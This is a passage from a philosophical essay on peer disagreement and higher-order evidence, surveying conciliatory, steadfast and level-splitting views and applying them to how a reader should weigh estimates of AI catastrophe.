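Whether to average the probabilities or take the geometric mean of the odds depends on what kind of mistake the reader thinks has occurred. If one person has probably blundered and the other is right, with no way to tell which, then 50% and 2% are equally likely to be correct, and the simple average follows. If both have probably weighed many considerations slightly wrong, the geometric mean of the odds is more natural. It also gives the same result whether the two estimates are combined before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose both people learn something that is four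 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The simple average gives 58% if they average before updating and 44% if they update first, while the geometric mean gives 36% in either order. Disputes about AI often depend on a single step, such as whether trained systems will have long-term aims at all, and the case for the simple average is stronger there.

Neither formula works in every case. Christensen imagines being 92% confident of something, after allowing for his own possible mistakes, and then learning that a peer is 91% confident. He thinks he should become *more* confident, because the peer's result supports his own, but either kind of average would lower his confidence. He thinks a general formula for responding to disagreement is a long way off.

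### Counting oneself as one voice

Gregory Lewis defends one of the strongest conciliatory views in his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He argues that in virtually all cases people should adopt the combined view of their peers and superiors on a question, counting their own impression as just one more opinion. Elga accepts the same result when there are many peers. If 99 people whom Ann counts as peers have each judged a question independently, her own judgement should count for about a hundredth of the total.

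In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are perfect peers who have argued at length over whether a tree is an oak. Adam is 80% confident that it is, and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, and over thousands of such trees he would do better with that policy than by siding with either. Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider knows about their reliability, so Lewis thinks they should say 60% too. If Adam raises the figure because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he counts the leaves twice, since they are why he said 80% originally.

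On this approach, someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% because of the AI argument, and who has nine peers at 2%, would move to about 7% by simple averaging. Finding the argument unanswerable would make little difference if those nine people already know it. Lewis describes newcomers to economics who discover a knock-down argument against the minimum wage and then learn that economists, who all know the argument, remain divided. An outsider can learn almost nothing from the newcomers' enthusiasm. The same is true of a sceptic's confidence that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI, since specialists have long known that argument.

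Modesty can raise an estimate as well as lower it. A reader at 2% who learns that the relevant experts average 10% has to move up, even if the argument didn't impress them. The result depends heavily on how one summarises the experts' estimates. If eight of them say 1% and two say 60%, the average is 12.8%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 2.7%, and the median is 1%.

Lewis wants people to keep thinking for themselves, because otherwise nobody would find anything new. He has them keep two numbers, one for how things look "by my lights" and one for what they believe all things considered. The convinced reader could say 50% by their own lights and 7% all things considered, and go on arguing for the 50% in case they are the rare dissenter who is right. Lewis thinks the first number is usually the better one to publish. Suppose Adam's impression is 80%, and Beatrice and Charlie each have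 an impression of 40%. Beatrice averages hers with Adam's and announces 60%. If Charlie then averages Adam's 80%, Beatrice's 60% and his own 40%, he gets 60%. The three original impressions average only 53%, because Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. In a small field like AI safety, where people read each other's estimates, ten similar numbers may reflect far fewer than ten separate judgements.

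### Who counts as a peer on AI

All this assumes that the reader can tell who their peers are. Elga says he has no theory of how to rate an adviser, and he thinks finding one is as large a problem as working out when evidence supports a hypothesis. Rating advisers is particularly hard for AI catastrophe because no profession covers the subject. Machine-learning researchers know how training works. Forecasters have records that others can score, though mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Philosophers are practised at checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Safety specialists know the arguments best, but many of them entered the field because they found those arguments convincing. Surveys and tournaments can measure what each group believes, but not how much weight those beliefs deserve.

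Lewis offers two cases that point in opposite directions. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would probably have denied that a bomb thousands of times more powerful was on the way, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said it was. The right people to ask were the small group working on it. But most philosophers of religion believe in God, while most other philosophers don't, and Lewis suspects this is largely because believers are more likely to take up the subject. AI safety specialists could resemble either group. Lewis suggests looking at which way people change their minds when specialists and outsiders talk to each other. He concedes that the more a person sorts experts in this way, the closer they come to judging the question for themselves.

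The reader can reduce the problem by breaking the question up, since a person can be a peer on one matter and not on another. Carlsmith's premises make this possible, though the result again depends on the method of averaging. The convinced reader got to 49% by treating the third and fifth premises as certain, where Carlsmith gave each 40%. If they count Carlsmith as a peer and average with him on those two premises, each becomes 70% and the total falls to 24%. If they instead average their 49% with his corresponding total of 8%, they get 29%. Breaking the question up also lets the reader consult an engineer on one premise and an economist on another, but it gives them more places to make a convenient choice.

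Elga argues that in real controversies people often have no peers on the other side. In one of his examples, Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these issues. So even after setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann expects Beth to be wrong about it, and the Equal Weight View doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion equal weight. One might object that Ann should treat all these issues as a single disagreement and set aside her reasoning about all of them. Elga answers that if she set aside that much of her outlook, there would be no fact about what she thought of Beth's judgement.

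Veterans of the AI debate are often in this position. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's outlook and an engineer who thinks it fanciful may disagree about whether evolution is a good guide to machine learning, how suddenly new abilities appear, and whether anyone can reason usefully about systems that don't exist yet. Each therefore has grounds to expect the other to be wrong about catastrophe. But people who reason this way end up deferring mainly to those who already agree with them, which is a poor way to correct for the influence of a social circle like the one Carlsmith worries about. Elga replies that few people agree with their own side about everything, and that his view still demands much more deference than most people show.

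Christensen doubts that Ann is left with nothing to go on, since she knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He proposes that how far people should revise their views depends on how strong their independent reasons are for thinking the other person equally well placed, so they should revise gradually less as the disagreement widens. He rejects the stricter rule that people must give way unless they can show, on independent grounds, that they are better placed. Under that rule, they would have to give way to a man in a foil hat who disputes nearly everything, because they would have no independent grounds left. Katia Vavova makes a related demand for independent reasons in her work on debunking.

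Christensen lets repeated disagreement count against a person in some cases. If a stranger in a meteorology seminar contradicts him on two dozen claims, one of the two people is probably hopeless at meteorology, and Christensen may have better grounds for ruling himself out than for ruling out the stranger. But this inference requires the claims to be largely independent, and disagreements about AI tend to be connected. Two people who disagree about whether training produces stable long-term aims will also disagree about a dozen related points, so their thirteen disagreements are closer to a single one.

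Elga's exemption also hardly applies to the reader who started at 2%. Someone who first met the argument last week has few settled views on the allied questions, and so has little reason to discount the judgment of people who reject it. Elga also treats a person's past self as one more adviser, and thinks they should give their former opinion much less weight after an idea has reorganised their thinking about a whole cluster of issues. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could easily have that effect, but so could a mistaken book such as Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*.

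### Disagreement about disagreement

Many philosophers reject conciliatory views, and a conciliatory philosopher presumably has to take their disagreement into account too. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that this makes the Equal Weight View hard to believe, simply because not everyone believes it.

Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, describes a philosopher called Connie who is 99% confident in a conciliatory view until she talks to Steadman, an equally able philosopher who is just as confident in a steadfast one. Connie follows her view and drops to about 50%. But now she thinks it equally likely that she should have ignored Steadman and stayed at 99%, so she moves up to about 75%, halfway between the two. Her renewed confidence in the conciliatory view then makes her conciliate more, which takes her down to about 62%, and so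 on. The sequence can settle at around two-thirds. Even there, her reasoning is odd, because the more likely she thinks the view is, the more it pushes her to doubt it.

In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2007) argues that conciliatory views can give contradictory instructions, which he considers a deeper problem than instability. Suppose a method prescribes one belief after its user sees lightning and then a rainbow, but also requires switching to a rival method after the lightning, and the rival prescribes a different belief. Nobody can follow both instructions. Conciliatory views have the same problem whenever respected people reject them, so Elga concludes that they "stand refuted". He proposes instead that people give ground on most matters but not on how to respond to disagreement. He denies that this exception is special pleading, because any fundamental method that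 could recommend its own rejection would have the same flaw.

Christensen finds the exception hard to accept. Someone who made it would have to be certain of a difficult philosophical theory that many better philosophers reject. They would have to believe either that they are unusually reliable on this one topic or that they happened to get lucky, and conciliatory views are meant to discourage such beliefs. Blessenohl's *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary* also rejects Elga's defence of the exception.

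Christensen answers that Connie can lose confidence in the conciliatory view and still follow it. The view sets how confident she should be in various claims, including the view itself, but it doesn't require her to stop following it once she doubts it. That requirement comes from a separate principle, that people's beliefs should fit their views about which beliefs are rational. Christensen accepts that principle too, and admits that Connie violates it. She has a mild case of epistemic akrasia, which means holding a belief while thinking one's evidence doesn't support it. He thinks two genuine ideals conflict here and that she can't satisfy both. In an interview with 3:16 AM, he said he was probably a bit more confident in conciliationism than it allows.

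Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, argues that the view permanently undermines itself and that philosophers should abandon it. But the objection applies to far more than the Equal Weight View. Christensen imagines someone who thinks about a complex issue for ten minutes, then learns that many people, most of them cleverer, have studied it at length and unanimously reached the opposite conclusion. Surely that person should become less confident. Yet any rule requiring this could undermine itself in the same way if enough clever people came to reject it.

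A reader therefore can't use the puzzle as a reason to ignore everyone who disagrees about AI. If they were evenly torn between averaging with their friend, which gives 26%, and staying at 50%, mixing the two would give 38%. If they followed Christensen, they would stay at 26% and admit to doubts about the averaging rule.

### The charge of throwing evidence away

Thomas Kelly objects that when peers split the difference, facts about what they happen to believe swamp the original evidence. In a case that Christensen adapts from him, two peers called Right and Wrong look at the same evidence, which supports a claim to a degree of 20%. Right says 20% and Wrong says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, as though it made no difference that Right had read the evidence correctly. A second pair does even worse, because one says 70%, the other says 90%, and they settle on 80%. Kelly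 doubts that rational belief "is so easy to come by".

If conciliatory views implied that, two people who had both misread the case for AI catastrophe could make their opinions rational just by comparing them. Christensen agrees that this would be very damaging, but denies that it follows. The Equal Weight View is a rule for responding to one piece of evidence, a peer's dissent. Someone who misjudges the other evidence and then responds correctly to the dissent still holds a belief based on a bad inference. Wrong should have been at 20% from the start, and moving to 50% doesn't correct that mistake.

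Kelly can object further that Right and Wrong now seem to have the same evidence, which is the original material plus the fact that one of them said 20% and the other 80%. Christensen answers that the same fact can mean different things to different people, just as Aisha's altitude casts doubt on her own answer but not on a colleague's answer from the ground. Right can check her thinking against Wrong's opinion, but not against her own. A third person who correctly assessed the evidence at 20%, and then heard from both of them, would have one opinion in support and one against, and should end up below 50%.

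In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz propose Evidential Calibration, a principle meant to let both kinds of evidence count. Kelly's view also gives disagreement some weight, but it relies more heavily on the original evidence. That is hard for the reader of an AI argument to do in practice, because she is entitled to more than 50% confidence in her reading only if she is Right, and being Wrong feels exactly the same from the inside.

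## Steadfast views: keeping what the first-order evidence supports

On a steadfast view, a person may keep and trust the belief that their first-order evidence supports, even after learning that they may have reasoned badly. If the case for AI catastrophe supports a probability of 50%, a reader who saw this can stay at 50% when an equally well-informed friend says 2%. If it supports only 2%, the friend can keep their estimate and the reader should lower theirs. Defenders of steadfast views disagree about how much higher-order evidence should count, and about whether they are describing ideal reasoners or ordinary ones.

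### Kelly's two views

Conciliatory philosophers say that two peers who disagree are in symmetrical positions, so neither has grounds to favour their own answer. Thomas Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), replies that the symmetry lasts only until they assess the evidence. If one then assesses it better, that is a relevant difference between them. They can still be peers, just as one of two equally skilled chess players sometimes wins decisively. On Kelly's view, whoever weighed the evidence correctly can therefore keep their original answer.

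Kelly also suspects that people who adjust to a peer's opinion count the same evidence twice. An insurance company charges teenagers more because it can't see how each of them drives. If it could, it wouldn't need to consider their ages. Similarly, a friend's opinion about AI is useful to someone who hasn't seen the friend's reasons, but may add nothing once they have. Kelly doesn't think this argument is decisive, and the comparison has a weakness. The insurer can look at the driving record, but the reader has to interpret a long argument and might misread it, and the friend's opinion is evidence about whether the reader has misread it.

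Kelly's third argument uses Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two from someone who has predicted the choice. Philosophers are divided on it. Suppose a tyrant killed everyone who favoured taking one box. The survivors would all agree, but the case for taking two boxes would be no better. Kelly then imagines a world without a tyrant, where everyone who studies the problem happens to find the one-box arguments more convincing. He thinks a student there should reach the same conclusion as a student here, because the arguments are the same. By this reasoning, the case for AI catastrophe would be exactly as strong if nobody had ever founded an institute to study it. The second example is less persuasive than the first, though, because many careful people independently finding an argument convincing would be some evidence for it, and killing its opponents would not.

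Kelly later accepted part of this in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, which imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and is rightly almost certain of it. She shows the proof to one colleague after another, and each independently says it is unsound. They are all mistaken, but Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to stay almost certain. He also thinks she should lose a little confidence after the first colleague. Otherwise she could ignore each colleague in turn and stay almost certain. She has to become less confident because she can't be certain that she is the one who is right.

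Kelly calls his revised position the Total Evidence View. It holds that what people should believe depends on both the original evidence and what their peers concluded from it, and he says there is no general rule about which matters more. If two people watch a very close horse race from equally good positions and see different winners, they should both suspend judgement, because each had only a glimpse. If a friend says that one person's share of a restaurant bill is $450, but the whole bill was less than that, the arithmetic almost completely outweighs the friend's opinion.

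The case for AI catastrophe lies between these examples, probably nearer to the horse race. Carlsmith's premises are forecasts, and he gives several of them figures like 40%, which he wouldn't defend as precise. A reader who has judged the premises well still has much weaker evidence than a proof, so disagreement from a few peers should change that reader's view a lot. In practice, the revised view would require nearly as much change as a conciliatory one.

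The number of dissenters matters less if they didn't reach their opinions independently. Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly everyone of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. If safety researchers mostly learned the case for catastrophe from the same few writers, and engineers mostly learned to dismiss it from the same few supervisors, a reader should give less weight to the size of each group and more to the arguments themselves.

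Kelly also doubts that a body of evidence supports exactly one degree of confidence. If it allows a range, two people with different estimates within that range can discuss their disagreement and both reasonably keep their estimates. The evidence on AI may well allow a range, since Carlsmith's own estimate varied between 1% and 10%. But if the range included both 2% and 50%, the evidence would settle very little, and someone whose estimate was 50% could not claim that the argument required it.

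### Titelbaum and Smithies on ideal rationality

Michael Titelbaum defends a stricter view in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015). He argues that a rational person can never be wrong about what rationality requires in their situation or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, that "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". Suppose a reader's evidence requires 50% confidence, but a friend persuades them that it requires 2%. If they stay at 50%, they hold a belief they consider irrational. This is epistemic akrasia, which Titelbaum assumes is never rational. If they move to 2%, they fail to believe what their evidence requires. They are irrational either way, so accepting the friend's claim must already have been irrational.

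Titelbaum allows a rational person to be unsure which situation they are in. They could be wrong about whether a laboratory reported its results honestly, for example, but not about what the results would support if it had. Anyone who thinks that akrasia is sometimes rational, as Christensen does in Connie's case, can reject the argument at its first step. The conclusion is also very demanding, because it implies that a reader who accepted a distinguished logician's mistaken criticism of Carlsmith's argument would be irrational, however good the logician's record was.

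Declan Smithies, in *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, starts from another version of the hypoxia case. A pilot in Arizona wants to make a detour over the Grand Canyon. He knows how much fuel he has and how far he has to go, and correctly deduces that he has enough. His instruments then warn of hypoxia, but the warning is false, because the barometer is broken. Many philosophers would say that the warning weakens his evidence. Smithies argues that it can't:

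1. What the pilot knows about the fuel and the distance entails that he has enough.
2. Adding a further fact, such as a risk of hypoxia, never undoes an entailment.
3. The warning doesn't make the fuel reading or the distance any less probable, since the danger is to his arithmetic and not to his eyesight.
4. A conclusion is always at least as probable as the premises that entail it, taken together.
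5. So his evidence supports the conclusion as strongly as it did before.

Smithies concludes that evidence can mislead people about how well they responded to it, but never about what it supports. An ideally rational reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would therefore always know how probable their evidence made a catastrophe, however many people disagreed. They might still doubt their motives for holding that belief. Smithies compares this to a philanthropist who knows that giving money away is right but suspects he does it for applause.

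This helps an actual reader less than it might seem. The pilot knows his premises are true, and only his deduction is in doubt. The deduction in Carlsmith's argument is easy, since anyone can multiply six probabilities. The doubt is about the probabilities themselves, which the evidence doesn't entail. Smithies also doesn't offer his view as permission to ignore warnings. He calls the pilot's decision to carry on "grossly irrational", and explains this partly by a lower standard of rationality for people who aren't ideal. He also suggests that the pilot's belief, though well supported, may not be properly based on what supports it.

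### Fantl on arguments with no visible flaw

Kelly, Titelbaum and Smithies mostly discuss someone who has assessed the evidence correctly. Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, discusses someone who can't fault an argument against their view. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" when someone has spent a reasonable time on it, finds every step compelling and can't say what is wrong with it. He argues that this person can still know its conclusion is false.

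Everyone accepts this in some cases. People who can't answer Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves still know that things move. A murderer who is baffled to learn that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon still knows who did it. Fantl extends the point to controversial subjects in which a person has no special training:

1. If such a person knows a controversial claim, an apparently flawless argument against it could easily exist. Clever people are trying to write one, and they may use methods that the person can't judge.
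2. If such an argument could easily exist, finding out that it does exist will sometimes make no difference to whether the person knows.
3. People without special training do know some controversial claims, such as that vaccines don't cause autism.
4. So they sometimes still know a claim after meeting an argument against it that they can't fault.

Fantl illustrates the second step with *The Lord of the Rings*. Sam looks into a magic mirror, sees his home being destroyed, and decides to go back. Galadriel reminds him that before he looked, he hadn't wanted to go home, although he knew that evil things might well be happening there.

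Fantl supports this with Bayes's rule. If a misleading argument is about as likely to look flawless as any other argument, finding no flaw should leave the person as confident as before. This is the same discount for convincing arguments, expressed as how much confidence the person keeps. A convincing argument for catastrophe lowers a reader's confidence that there will be none from 98% to only 97% if the reader finds no flaw in 60% of arguments for false conclusions. If that rate is 10%, confidence falls to 84.5%, which is probably too low for knowledge.

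Amateurs can sometimes dismiss an argument that experts can't, because an amateur who finds no flaw can say that they wouldn't have noticed it anyway. Fantl doesn't think this makes ignorance an advantage overall, because amateurs are less likely to know the answer already, and experts find the flaws in more of the bad arguments.

He adds that the more kinds of evidence an argument uses, the more background a person needs to judge it. The case for AI catastrophe draws on machine learning, evolution, economics and the theory of rational choice, and few people know all four. So it wouldn't be surprising if the argument were wrong and most readers couldn't see why.

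### Whether the sceptic already knows better

Fantl's argument applies only to people who already know what they believe and whose belief rests on a kind of evidence they can judge. He gives the example of someone who can't assess climate data but knows that scientists agree about global warming. If a maverick shows them a clever scientific argument against it, they can set the argument aside because they are competent to judge testimony, though not the science. Someone who doubts AI catastrophe can't rely on testimony in this way, because the specialists disagree.

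Fantl argues that sceptics can't defend their view just by saying they have seen no sign of a catastrophe coming. Most people know that no mammal has 37 legs because nobody has ever seen one, but they would no longer know this after an apparent sighting. Similarly, someone who doubts a claim only because nothing supports it has to reconsider when they meet an argument that seems to support it.

A sceptic could instead point to earlier predictions of disaster that came to nothing. Fantl calls this a "here-we-go-again" induction, and mentions in a note that people may be too easily tempted by arguments that a new technology is dangerous. He would like some version of the induction to work, but worries that it proves too much, because scientific arguments have also often turned out to be wrong, and few people want to dismiss current science for that reason.

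How surprised the sceptic is also matters. In one of Fantl's examples, a surgeon tells a patient that their wrist is broken. The patient then sees their X-ray on another doctor's desk with a note saying that no fracture is visible. The patient can't read X-rays, but they no longer know that the wrist is broken, because they wouldn't have expected such an X-ray to exist if it were. Similarly, someone who assumed that no serious researcher expected an AI catastrophe should change their mind somewhat on learning that many do, even before reading their arguments. Someone who already knew this has less reason to change their mind.

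Fantl's view also gives a newly convinced reader reason to be suspicious of their own side. He says that people who are new to a subject often get too excited about the first arguments they come up with. Until they know the field better, they should conclude only that they have an argument they can't find a flaw in. A reader whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe jumped from 2% to 50% last week is in that position. At 50% they don't claim to know whether a catastrophe will happen, so Fantl's defence of knowledge doesn't help them. It could help a veteran who knows that the danger is serious and then meets a reassuring argument based on economic models they can't assess.

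Some texts are harder to dismiss than others on this account. Fantl thinks good authors raise one objection after another to their own position partly because it trains the reader to judge the argument. Carlsmith does this when he gives his doubts about each premise. A reader who has worked through those doubts, and perhaps Grace's list of gaps too, has less excuse for saying they wouldn't have noticed a mistake than one who has seen only a short, one-sided summary. But finding a flaw may also prove little because, as Fantl notes, people tend to find faults in arguments against their existing beliefs, whether or not the faults are real.

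### Yudkowsky against modesty

Yudkowsky defends trusting one's own reasoning in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book that criticises what he calls modest epistemology. His main example is the Bank of Japan, which employed economists far better qualified than he was. He still sided with economics bloggers who thought the bank was creating too little money, at great cost to the country. The bank changed course under a new governor in 2013, and Yudkowsky takes the growth that followed as evidence that the bloggers were right.

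People usually defer to an institution because they assume somebody would already have noticed and corrected an obvious mistake. Yudkowsky argues that whether anyone corrects it depends on incentives. The bank's officials gained little personally from a better policy, and outsiders who saw the mistake couldn't make money by fixing it. He thinks people should look for such reasons a particular institution might fail, rather than assume it knows better than they do. He also thinks they should spend most of their time on the question itself rather than on whether they are qualified to answer it, and should make predictions and bets to test their judgement.

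This could support a reader who trusts the case for AI catastrophe over the assurances of AI companies, which have obvious reasons to play down the danger. It could equally support a sceptic who thinks that safety organisations have little incentive to publish reassuring conclusions. Even a conciliatory philosopher could accept these reasons for distrusting the other side, because they don't depend on the disputed argument.

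Yudkowsky's example of the Japanese economy is less useful for the question of AI catastrophe. Anyone could see what happened to the economy within a few years, and he was choosing between two groups of economists, not relying on his reasoning alone. A person who trusts their own judgement about AI catastrophe can bet on smaller questions, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year, but they won't get the same kind of feedback on whether those systems will eventually take control.

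### Dogmatism and the pilot

Steadfast views look dogmatic because they seem to let people decide in advance to ignore any evidence against their beliefs. Saul Kripke stated the problem as a paradox. Someone who knows that Tom stole a book also knows that any evidence of Tom's innocence is misleading, so it seems they can ignore it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman answered that new evidence can make them stop knowing that Tom stole the book, and then they no longer know that the evidence is misleading. Fantl accepts this for evidence that comes as a surprise, so a reader who has never heard a serious argument about AI can't use his view to refuse to listen. He defends only people who already expected such arguments to exist and whose belief was strong enough to survive them.

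Kelly's first view still seems to imply that a pilot who did the sum correctly may fly on, which most people find reckless. If 100 pilots at Aisha's altitude all trust their calculations, about 50 of them will have the wrong answer. A steadfast philosopher can say that the others were rational, but no pilot could use this to decide whether to turn back.

Steadfast philosophers can reply that a standard of good reasoning differs from a method for meeting it. "Buy shares that will go up" is a correct standard for an investor, even though it is useless as advice. They can also cite Sophie Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield, who point out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, that someone who always reasons perfectly would become less accurate by giving way to doubts about their reasoning. But real pilots and readers don't reason perfectly, and those who have made a mistake would often become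 more accurate by giving way. Whether to be steadfast therefore depends partly on how likely a person is to be right, which is the higher-order question that people should ignore under the strictest steadfast views.

The pilot objection is also more serious for some steadfast people than for others. A developer who stays at 2%, dismisses every critic and builds a superintelligence is like the pilot who flies on over the Pacific. Someone who stays at 50% and wants developers to wait is more like the pilot who turns back. Waiting has downsides too, but waiting unnecessarily is usually easier to reverse than building a superintelligence by mistake.

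Kelly advises a reader who can't tell whether they reasoned correctly to compare their reasoning with that of the person who disagrees. Kelly likens this to opening up two equally reliable thermometers that disagree to see how they work, instead of only comparing their readings. The reader at 50% can ask the friend at 2% which of Carlsmith's premises they reject, and why. The friend may mention something the reader overlooked, which would be new first-order evidence. If they have both considered everything and still disagree, the reader has to judge whose reasoning is better. Kelly acknowledges the worry that the reader may be no better at this than someone who opens two thermometers and can't tell which one is broken.

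## Level-splitting: keeping the belief while doubting its basis

Someone who can't tell whether they or a friend reasoned better about AI has to judge both how likely a catastrophe is and how likely their evidence makes it. Most of the philosophers discussed so far think the two answers should match, but level-splitters think they don't have to. They hold that first-order evidence determines what a person should believe, while higher-order evidence determines only what they should think about whether that belief is rational.

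Aisha, for example, should be confident that she can reach Hawaii, because her gauges and maps do support that conclusion. But she should also take the risk of hypoxia seriously, and so believe that the gauges and maps may well not support that conclusion. On a strict steadfast view, she should dismiss the hypoxia warning altogether.

If the case for AI catastrophe really does support a probability of 50%, a level-splitting reader should believe 50%. Once they learn how often such arguments mislead people, they should also believe that their evidence probably doesn't support 50%. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that it supports only 2%, and a 20% chance that it supports 50%. Their best estimate of the rational figure is then 11.6%, yet they stay at 50%. This is an extreme case of epistemic akrasia, which Titelbaum assumes is never rational. Level-splitting doesn't justify 50% for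 someone who has misread the argument. If the argument supports only 3%, they should believe 3%, however sound 50% seems.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Allen Coates, Brian Weatherson, Timothy Williamson and Ralph Wedgwood among the defenders of level-splitting. Leon's *Has Horowitz Split Level-Splitting?* retells two examples that make the view attractive. In Weatherson's, a professor gives a student sophisticated arguments for Kant's doctrine that lying is always wrong. A murderer then asks the student where their roommate is. The student ought to lie, and having good reason to accept a mistaken theory doesn't change that. In Williamson's, a careful reasoner establishes a long series of claims and deduces that they are all true. People often make mistakes in deductions that long, so as far as she can tell, she has probably made one. But she hasn't,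 and Williamson thinks she still knows her conclusion. A reader who had worked correctly through every step of the case for AI catastrophe would be in a similar position, except that several of the steps are forecasts rather than deductions.

### Rules that can't anticipate every doubt

In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2013) argues in detail for keeping a belief despite doubts about the reasoner. She assumes a belief is rational when it comes from following a correct rule, such as "believe what you seem to see, unless you have reason to think appearances are misleading here". This rule easily accounts for ordinary counter-evidence, such as learning that a red light is shining on a wall.

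Suppose someone sees snow falling outside and is then told, falsely, that they have taken a drug that makes people misjudge how things seem to them. This is no reason to think that appearances are a bad guide to the weather, and it really does seem to them that it is snowing. The rule therefore still requires them to believe that it is snowing.

A philosopher who thinks the news about the drug defeats the belief must add the condition that no belief is rational if its holder has strong evidence that it came from bad reasoning. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that this creates a conflict. In her example, Suzy follows a correct rule to a conclusion and then gets misleading evidence that she reasoned badly. The rule still requires her to believe the conclusion. But supporters of higher-order defeat say she should suspend judgement, and if that is rational, some correct rule must require it too. Correct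 rules would then require her both to believe the conclusion and to suspend judgement about it.

The obvious repair is to exempt people from the original rule when they have evidence that they are misapplying it. But they can also get evidence that they have misapplied the amended rule, exception included, and each further exception would leave room for another. For example, a reader of arguments about AI might decide to believe what an argument supports, except where they have a poor record with arguments of that kind. If they then learn that people who use this exception mostly use it against conclusions they dislike, they need an exception to the exception, and someone could cast doubt on that as well.

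Ranking the rules only postpones the problem. A rule about heeding warnings could override the rules about seeing and deducing, but a person can have evidence that this ranking is wrong or that they have misapplied it. Resolving that doubt takes a higher ranking, which can be doubted in the same way. The rankings either continue without end or stop at one that no evidence can defeat.

Lasonen-Aarnio also considers an "Über-rule", which gives the rational response to every possible situation, including any doubts the person has. She imagines someone looking up their own situation on a chart of this rule when a trustworthy oracle tells them that the entry is wrong. The rule's defenders can change the entry, or leave it blank and say that no response is rational there. She grants that such a rule may be possible but doubts that anyone could write it down or use it for guidance, and it would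 make all the familiar rules of good reasoning incorrect. It is also indefeasible by definition, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, anyone who accepts one indefeasible rule has to explain why the ordinary rule that Suzy followed couldn't be indefeasible too.

Another option is to accept that Suzy will be irrational whatever she does. Christensen says something like this about Aisha, though he thinks lowering her confidence is her best response. Lasonen-Aarnio asks what makes it the best. The conflicting rules don't settle that, so some ranking of the responses must, and rankings lead back to the regress. She concludes that a belief can be rational even when its holder has strong evidence that it isn't. That evidence may show that they should believe their rule is flawed, but it doesn't follow that they should stop using it.

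She doesn't claim to have refuted every alternative. Darren Bradley has defended the Über-rule, and Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, notes that some theories of higher-order defeat escape her main argument. The regress is also a smaller problem for a reader than for a theorist. It suggests that nobody can write a usable rule for every possible doubt, but a reader has only a few doubts to respond to. Joshua Schechter suggests that imperfect reasoners may stop checking themselves once they have done what they can.

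Whether level-splitting helps with arguments about AI depends largely on the reader's evidence. A reader may call one of Carlsmith's premises 40% likely, or certain, only because it seemed so after careful thought. How often such impressions are right then directly affects the premise's probability, as it did in the calculation that raised 2% only to 3%. Lasonen-Aarnio is sympathetic to treating higher-order evidence as just more evidence, though she doubts that it would defeat beliefs as systematically as her opponents want. If a reader has little more than an impression, higher-order evidence could easily lower the probability that their total evidence supports. A level-splitter can tell this reader to stay at 50% only if the case for catastrophe supports 50% apart from how convincing it seems.

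### Ten arguments counted as ten successes

Sophie Horowitz's best-known example against level-splitting is about a tired detective. Sam has worked all night on a jewel theft and concludes that Lucy did it, which his evidence does support. His partner tells him that his late-night reasoning has been sloppy nine times out of the last ten. If Sam splits levels, he still believes that Lucy is guilty, but also believes that his evidence probably doesn't support this. Horowitz points out that he can infer from these two beliefs that the evidence is misleading and he just got lucky. But being tired is a very poor reason to think that the evidence is misleading.

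It gets worse if Sam does this repeatedly, because he can then build himself a fine track record out of nothing. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Suppose a reader works through ten separate arguments about AI. One concludes that training gives systems long-term aims, another that safety tests wouldn't reveal those aims, and so on. The reader knows that only about half of the conclusions they accept on this subject are true. Suppose also that the evidence strongly supports all ten. A level-splitting reader could then reason as follows:

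1. They accept each conclusion, while doubting in each case that the evidence supports it.
2. They remember reaching all ten conclusions, and they believe that all ten are true, so they count ten correct answers out of ten.
3. Someone who is right half the time would manage that only once in 1,024 attempts. Someone who is right 95% of the time would manage it in about 60% of attempts.
4. They decide that they are almost certainly a good judge of arguments about AI, and that the warning about their record doesn't apply to them.

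The supposed evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 600, but the reader only compared their answers with their own beliefs and never found out whether any of the conclusions was true. Elga called a similar inference absurd in a case where two friends watch horse races without learning the official results.

A reader who reached a final estimate of 50% by treating Carlsmith's third and fifth premises as certain can't count that estimate as a success, but could count their judgments of those two premises.

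If the reader can rely on the ten conclusions to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, they need some special reason not to rely on them to estimate their own accuracy. A level-splitter might say that the reader may believe the conclusions but not use them to grade themselves, but it is hard to see why. Leon replies on Sam's behalf that Sam needn't decide that his evidence is misleading. He could leave open where it points until the morning, or become less confident that Lucy is guilty. Both are sensible, but if Sam becomes less confident, he has let the warning change his first-order belief, which is what conciliatory philosophers recommend. If he only leaves open where the evidence points and stays sure of her guilt, he can still count the case as a success.

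### The unmarked clock

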